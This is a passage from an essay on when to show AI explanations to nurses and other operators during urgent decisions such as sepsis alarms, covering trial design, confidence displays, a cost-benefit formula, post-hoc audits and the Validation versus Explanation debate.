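Here feature scores lower overreliance by 10 percentage points when there is no deadline, but have no effect on it when there is one. Researchers who tested only the untimed conditions would therefore recommend feature scores. If they tested only the conditions in the first column, they would learn that deadlines are harmful but nothing about the effect of explanations.

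Such an experiment would be large. To detect that 10-point difference between the two rows, with the same chance of detection and significance level as in the last section, researchers would need about 730 judgements of wrong advice in each of the four cells. If each nurse judges four pieces of wrong advice in a single cell, they would need about 730 nurses. They could recruit fewer if the same nurses worked both with and without a deadline, but hurried habits from the timed cases might then carry over into the untimed ones.

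A hospital deciding only about its own alarm can run a smaller trial, because it doesn't need the untimed groups. It can give two groups of nurses the real deadline and show feature scores to one of them. Detecting a fall in overreliance from 60 to 50 per cent would take about 385 judgements of wrong advice per group, or a little under 200 nurses in total if each makes four such judgements. Most wards couldn't recruit that many nurses alone, but several hospitals using the same alarm could run the trial together in a simulator.

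## Deciding what to show before, during and after an urgent decision

Hospitals have to decide what to put on the screen even before several of them have run such a trial. Nurses can learn some things about the model in training, weeks before an alarm, and investigators can study a full explanation days after one. Only information that helps within the few seconds of the decision needs to appear beside the alarm, where it takes up the nurse's attention.

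### Error rates, practice and limits before the alarm

Trainers can tell nurses how often the alarm is wrong, for which patients it is wrong most often, and what it may trigger. Using invented figures, a trainer might say, "About four in five of these alarms are false. On the day after surgery it is nine in ten, because an operation also raises the heart rate." Recalling this during an alarm takes almost no time. Nurses can also practise on recorded alarms, some of them false, and find out straight away which ones they misjudged.

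A briefing should describe the cases where the model fails as well as its overall error rate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with one panel missing and told them that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. People got 37.0 per cent of the puzzles right alone. After seeing the AI's answer they got only 49.8 per cent right, because they knew roughly how often the AI was right but not in which cases. If the 76 per cent held for these puzzles, they would have done far better by copying every answer.

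Limiting what an alarm can trigger protects patients even if the nurse misreads everything on the screen. The hospital might let an alarm send a nurse to the bedside but not start antibiotics or cancel a routine check. Following a false alarm then takes a few minutes but doesn't lead to unnecessary treatment. The limit also slows the response to true alarms, because someone has to confirm them. If staff ignore the limit, the records will show treatments that began before anyone had examined the patient.

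Failures in training are harder to notice. Staff leave, the vendor updates the model, and the error rates in the briefing go out of date. The hospital can count its true and false alarms again every month and occasionally ask nurses what they think the error rates are.

### What to show beside the alarm

The quickest display shows only the AI's advice. Cohen and colleagues gave another 100 people the same kind of puzzle. Accuracy was 24.6 per cent without AI and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent in the four groups that saw its answer. Three of these groups also saw probabilities, a heat map or written reasons, but none was significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the answer. However, a nurse who sees only the advice can't tell from the display whether an alarm is true or false. A hospital can spot this problem by checking whether nurses respond to true and false alarms at the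 same rate.

Showing calibrated confidence adds a single number, such as a 30 per cent chance that the alarm is true, which a nurse can read in about a second.

Experiments with such displays have had mixed results. In the visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 16.2 per cent for people who saw a language model's written reasons. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice that was right 60 per cent of the time:

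| Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reasons written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only its choice, but they also followed fewer of its right ones and ended up slightly less accurate. They still rated their trust at 4.0 out of 5. These experiments are a weak test of calibrated confidence because the researchers chose questions so that six in ten of the AI's answers were right, which could have spoiled any calibration the probabilities had. The experiments also did not test the effect of a deadline.

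There is even less evidence from people at work. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) describes a study in which three experienced operators of an industrial press dealt with simulated faults. They saw either plain warnings or warnings with causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. Apak reports more balanced trust with the fuller display, but three people are too few to establish that. The extra information was also added all at once, so the study can't show whether the confidence cues helped.

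A confidence display is misleading when its percentages don't match how often its alarms are true. The hospital can check this by grouping past alarms by their stated confidence and counting how many in each group were true. If only 90 of 200 alarms marked "70 per cent" were true, the real figure is 45 per cent. A perfectly calibrated display can still be nearly useless if every alarm reads "20 per cent", because staff can't tell which alarms are more likely to be true.

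Some systems can abstain, which means giving no advice when confidence is low or when the patient is unlike those in the training data. COMPOSER does the latter, which is why the title of the paper that introduced it includes "I don't know". Suppose 100 of 1,000 alarms are wrong, and a system abstains on the 80 with the lowest confidence, half of which are wrong. The share of wrong alarms falls from 10 per cent to 6.5 per cent (60 of 920). But the nurse has to judge the other 80 patients unaided, and 40 of them are deteriorating.

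Cohen and colleagues tested a related rule on answers they had already collected for the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's own answer. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent. The rule accepted 95.0 per cent of right advice, up from 75.8, but the share of wrong advice that was corrected fell from 37.5 to 31.2 per cent, because the rule overruled some people who had spotted a confident mistake by the AI. The result is promising, but nobody has yet made decisions with the rule in place.

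When an alarm system abstains, the main danger is that staff will take the lack of an alarm to mean the patient is well. The screen therefore has to show "Unable to assess this patient". The hospital should count how many patients deteriorate after the system abstains, and check whether it abstains more often for some groups than for others.

A designer can also point the nurse to raw evidence, such as "Lactate 4.1 at 02:10, sample waited 55 minutes, 1.8 yesterday". This makes no claim about how the model weighted lactate, and it saves her from opening the record, so checking takes less effort. The LSAT results offer some indirect support for this approach. Written reasons helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones on logic questions, which contain everything needed to check an argument about them. However, people with the best explanations still corrected fewer than half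 of the AI's mistakes. A patient's record also rarely settles a question as clearly as a logic question does.

A pointer can mislead if the designer selects only readings that support the alarm. Including the most reassuring reading as well would be fairer. If nurses accept more false alarms with the pointer than without it, they are probably treating it as a reason to accept the alarm instead of something to check.

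In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) consider feature scores and heat maps fast and intuitive enough for intensive care, and counterfactual explanations often too demanding. A list of factors can also show that a model is relying on an artefact. But in several of the trials described earlier, explanations made people accept wrong advice as well as right advice. A hospital will notice this only if it measures overreliance and underreliance separately.

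Brankovic and colleagues also recommend showing clinicians only relevant factors that they can act on, and leaving out others such as length of stay. This shortens the list, but if a long stay triggered the alarm, a list without it does not faithfully explain the alarm. A designer who leaves out such factors should call the list "readings to check" instead of "reasons for this alarm".

### Calculating whether a live explanation is worth showing

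Any of these additions can help with some alarms and harm with others. A hospital can add up the effects:

gain = *C* × *h* − *R* × *k* − *D*

*C* is the extra wrong advice that operators catch because of the explanation, and *h* is the harm of following one piece of wrong advice. *R* is the extra right advice that they reject, and *k* is the harm of rejecting one piece of right advice. *D* is the harm from the delay. The hospital should show the explanation only if the gain is positive.

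Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alarms are wrong, and that an explanation makes nurses reject an extra 10 per cent of the wrong alarms and an extra 2 per cent of the right ones. They then reject 10 more wrong alarms and 18 more right ones. The explanation adds more mistaken rejections than correct ones, even though its effect is five times as strong on wrong alarms, because there are nine times as many right alarms.

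Suppose that rejecting a correct alarm delays treatment by 20 minutes, and call that one unit of harm. If nurses spend 3 seconds on the explanation at each of 1,000 alarms, the total delay is 50 minutes, or 2.5 units of harm.

| Assumption | Wrong alarms caught | Right alarms rejected | Delay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally harmful | 10 | 18 | Not counted | −8 |
| Following a wrong alarm is twice as harmful | 20 | 18 | Not counted | +2 |
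| The same, with 3 seconds per alarm | 20 | 18 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

With these figures, the explanation is worth showing only if following a wrong alarm is the worse mistake and nurses can read the explanation in less than 2.4 seconds. Treating every second of delay as equally harmful is crude, since a 3-second wait would not harm many patients but might seriously harm a few.

The result can be very different when most alarms are false, as COMPOSER's were. If 800 of 1,000 alarms are false, the same percentages mean that nurses with the explanation reject 80 more false alarms but also 4 more true ones. Following a false alarm usually means a trip to the bedside, while rejecting a true one may lead to a death. Leaving aside any delay, the explanation helps overall only if rejecting a true alarm is less than 20 times as harmful as following a false one, and few hospitals would accept that it is.

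In the LSAT figures, showing probabilities rather than the answer alone led people to correct 7.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers but follow 7.5 points fewer of the right ones. In 100 questions, 40 of them with wrong advice, that is 3 more mistakes corrected and 4.5 more right answers rejected. Showing the probabilities would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice were more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If the advice were right nine times out of ten and people behaved the same way, it would have to be more than 9 times as harmful.

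*C* and *R* can also be negative. A merely persuasive explanation makes people catch fewer mistakes and reject correct advice less often, so it helps only where rejecting correct advice is the main problem. In the LSAT study, the language model's reasons led people to correct more wrong answers and also follow more right ones. Those reasons would be worth showing however harmful each kind of error was, as long as people had time to read them.

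The hospital should agree on what value to give each harm before it sees the trial results. Otherwise, someone will be tempted to choose values that justify a display the hospital has already paid for. It should also repeat the calculation with the least favourable figures that are plausible given the trial results. In the worked example, the gain before subtracting the harm from delay disappears if nurses catch 9 extra wrong alarms instead of 10.

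### Layered and adaptive displays

Designers of air traffic systems have tried offering more detail in layers, so that controllers can take as much as they have time for. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe an assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport, which has a single runway. One model estimates when each arriving aircraft will land. A second program then looks for the order of landings and take-offs that uses the runway for the least total time. Controllers see the result in four layers:

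| Layer | Content | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | New order and the main reason for a change | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | Data and steps behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Log of all changes, after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

The text in layer 2 gives the time when an aircraft should use the runway and, after a swap, which aircraft now comes first. The program writes it from fixed rules, without using feature scores. A controller can compare the time with the traffic outside, and the airport can later compare it with the actual landing time. But the text depends on the same estimates as the advice, so if the landing model misjudges an aircraft's approach, the displayed time will be wrong too.

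The design fits what controllers told the team they might want, with only the order and a brief reason at peak times and more detail in calmer periods. However, the reading times are targets, and the paper reports only early sessions with rough prototypes. The layers could fail if controllers open the third one when they should be watching the traffic, or never open it. The airport could detect either problem from a record of clicks.

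Some researchers want the system itself to choose how detailed an explanation to give. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose estimating an operator's workload, stress and emotions from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements. The system would use these to estimate trust and then adjust the explanation. For example, it could give a short summary to someone under a heavy load, who would not have to ask for it. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test it.

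The signals may be hard to interpret on a ward, where a nurse's heart may be racing from running down the corridor. The larger problem is that the framework aims to build trust. When the AI has performed badly, the framework suggests corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to win trust back. But a nurse is probably right to trust a poor alarm less, and reassuring her could increase overreliance. An adaptive display would need to pass the same test as a fixed one, with overreliance counted separately for each version it can show.

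### Full explanations after the decision

Once the patient is safe, there is time for explanations that were too slow to use during the emergency. An investigator can compare several explanation methods, query the model directly and ask the nurse what she saw. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, concludes that explanations can and should help people audit and monitor AI systems. Ghassemi is a leading critic of using explanations to justify individual medical decisions, so auditing and monitoring is one use that both critics and supporters accept.

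To make this possible, the system has to store the inputs, the model version, the output, what the screen showed and what the nurse did, with the time of each. If an engineer reruns the stored case and gets a different score, something is missing from the record, and any explanation computed from it may be wrong.

Reviewing many alarms together can also reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single one. Brankovic and colleagues suggest comparing the leading factors behind correct and incorrect outputs. If lactate was the leading factor in 60 per cent of false alarms but only 30 per cent of true ones, an engineer might look for a fault in how the laboratory handles samples. They warn that the factors behind correct and incorrect outputs can overlap, so such a difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish the cause. The hospital should choose alarms for these reviews at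 random, since staff mostly report the ones that ended badly.

Hindsight is the main hazard when reviewing a decision afterwards. A reviewer who knows that the patient died of sepsis will find "high lactate" a convincing reason for an alarm, and may blame the nurse for ignoring something that looked much less clear at the time. It helps if someone who doesn't know the outcome reads the record first. If two explanation methods give different factors, the reviewer should report both instead of choosing the one that fits their account of what happened.

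A patient or relative who appeals against a decision needs a different kind of explanation. They usually want to know what part the alarm played, which of the patient's data it used and whether a wrong entry changed the result. The legal duties described earlier mostly concern this explanation.

### Whether validation is enough

This arrangement relies mostly on testing the alarm and very little on explaining it during the decision. Researchers disagree about whether that is acceptable in principle. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions. On the Validation View, clinicians may rely on an opaque system once it has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and devices. The Explanation View also requires that they have access to an explanation of the particular output.

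Holm cites Ghassemi and colleagues and the philosopher Alex London for the comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it still relieved pain. Ghassemi and colleagues want AI systems validated in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better. *To explain or not to explain* reports a related argument, that health professionals would rather use a trustworthy source well than fully understand how it reached its answer.

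Critics of explanations also point to what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heat map may show that part of a lung was important, but not what the model found there, and a doctor will tend to assume it was whatever she noticed herself. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this mostly affects images, because a clinician knows what a glucose value means. They are partly right, since a nurse knows what lactate is, but a feature score doesn't show her what the model would do if the patient's lactate were higher.

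Cinà and colleagues object that validation can't guard against everything, since a model may become unreliable when its input data change, and they want clinicians to help notice when this happens. Suppose a new analyser reads lactate 20 per cent too high. The error rate measured in testing would no longer apply, and a nurse who kept seeing "high lactate" in the explanations for healthy-looking patients might report it. But a program that tracks the ward's average lactate would probably detect the change sooner, without taking up anyone's time during an alarm. The possibility of such changes is a good reason to keep validating the model and to have explanations ready for the engineer who investigates, but a weaker reason to show them to the nurse.

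An unusual patient is a harder case because monitoring measures average performance, and the tests may have included nobody with this patient's rare blood disorder. Feature scores can't make up for that, because the method produces them for any output, sensible or not. The nurse would get a more direct warning if the system withheld its prediction or displayed a note that the tests had excluded such patients.

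Holm argues that clinicians are responsible for the evidence they use, so they need to be able to justify it. He discusses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. A doctor who can't tell her why this is likely to work better than the alternatives can't help her make an informed choice, however accurate the system is.

Holm's requirement is convincing for a decision that doctor and patient can discuss for days. But Holm bases it on shared decision-making, and accepts that validated accuracy may be enough in some other cases. A nurse's decision about whether to call a doctor is probably one of those cases. She is still responsible for what she does, but she can justify it by what she found at the bedside, the alarm's tested error rate and the hospital's protocol.

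An explanation also helps her take responsibility only if it is roughly right. Holm compares post-hoc explanations to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) likewise argues that approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects every approximation, but physicists know when the gas law breaks down, and few vendors could say when their feature scores do. Trials of whether explanations make clinicians more accurate have had mixed results so far.

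The Validation View relies on validation that developers often skip. According to Marconi and Cabitza (2025), fewer than 4 per cent of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation, a test on data from somewhere else. Before a hospital relies on validation instead of showing explanations, it should check whether anyone has validated the model.

Several writers want both thorough evaluation and explanation. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between them a false dichotomy. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, would combine practical explanations with validation in real clinical settings. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, find limits to both approaches and propose "institutional explanations". A hospital could offer something like this in training by telling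 nurses who tested the alarm, on which patients, and why the hospital relies on it.

For an urgent alarm, the two views conflict less than they seem to. An explanation on the screen can change what nurses do, so the hospital has to validate it as part of the system. Someone who holds the Explanation View has as much reason as anyone to want that validation, because an explanation that leads nurses to follow more false alarms doesn't help them act responsibly.

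### A sign-off list

Brankovic and colleagues' checklist, CLIX-M, has 14 items covering an explanation's purpose, its clinical value, its technical quality and its limitations. They describe it as provisional and plan to consult a wider group of experts. It is mainly for people who develop, evaluate and report on explanations, and none of its items asks how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch or how many seconds they take. The list below draws on CLIX-M and adds what an urgent decision requires:

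| Before showing an explanation live, the hospital should have | CLIX-M items |
|---|---|
| A written statement of the question it answers, and for whom | 1 |
| Clinicians' ratings of its relevance and usefulness, for improving the display and not as proof that it is faithful | 2, 3, 4 |
| Results of a faithfulness test on the hospital's own alarms | 5 |
| A measure of how much it changes with the method, the settings or retraining | 6, 7 |
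| A warning to staff that the factors are not causes and don't indicate a treatment | 9, 14 |
| A comparison of the leading factors in true and false alarms | 12 |
| Reading times from real operators, including the slowest tenth | Added |
| A positive gain in a trial with wrong advice and the real deadline | Added |
| A named person who can switch it off, and the error rates at which they must | Added |
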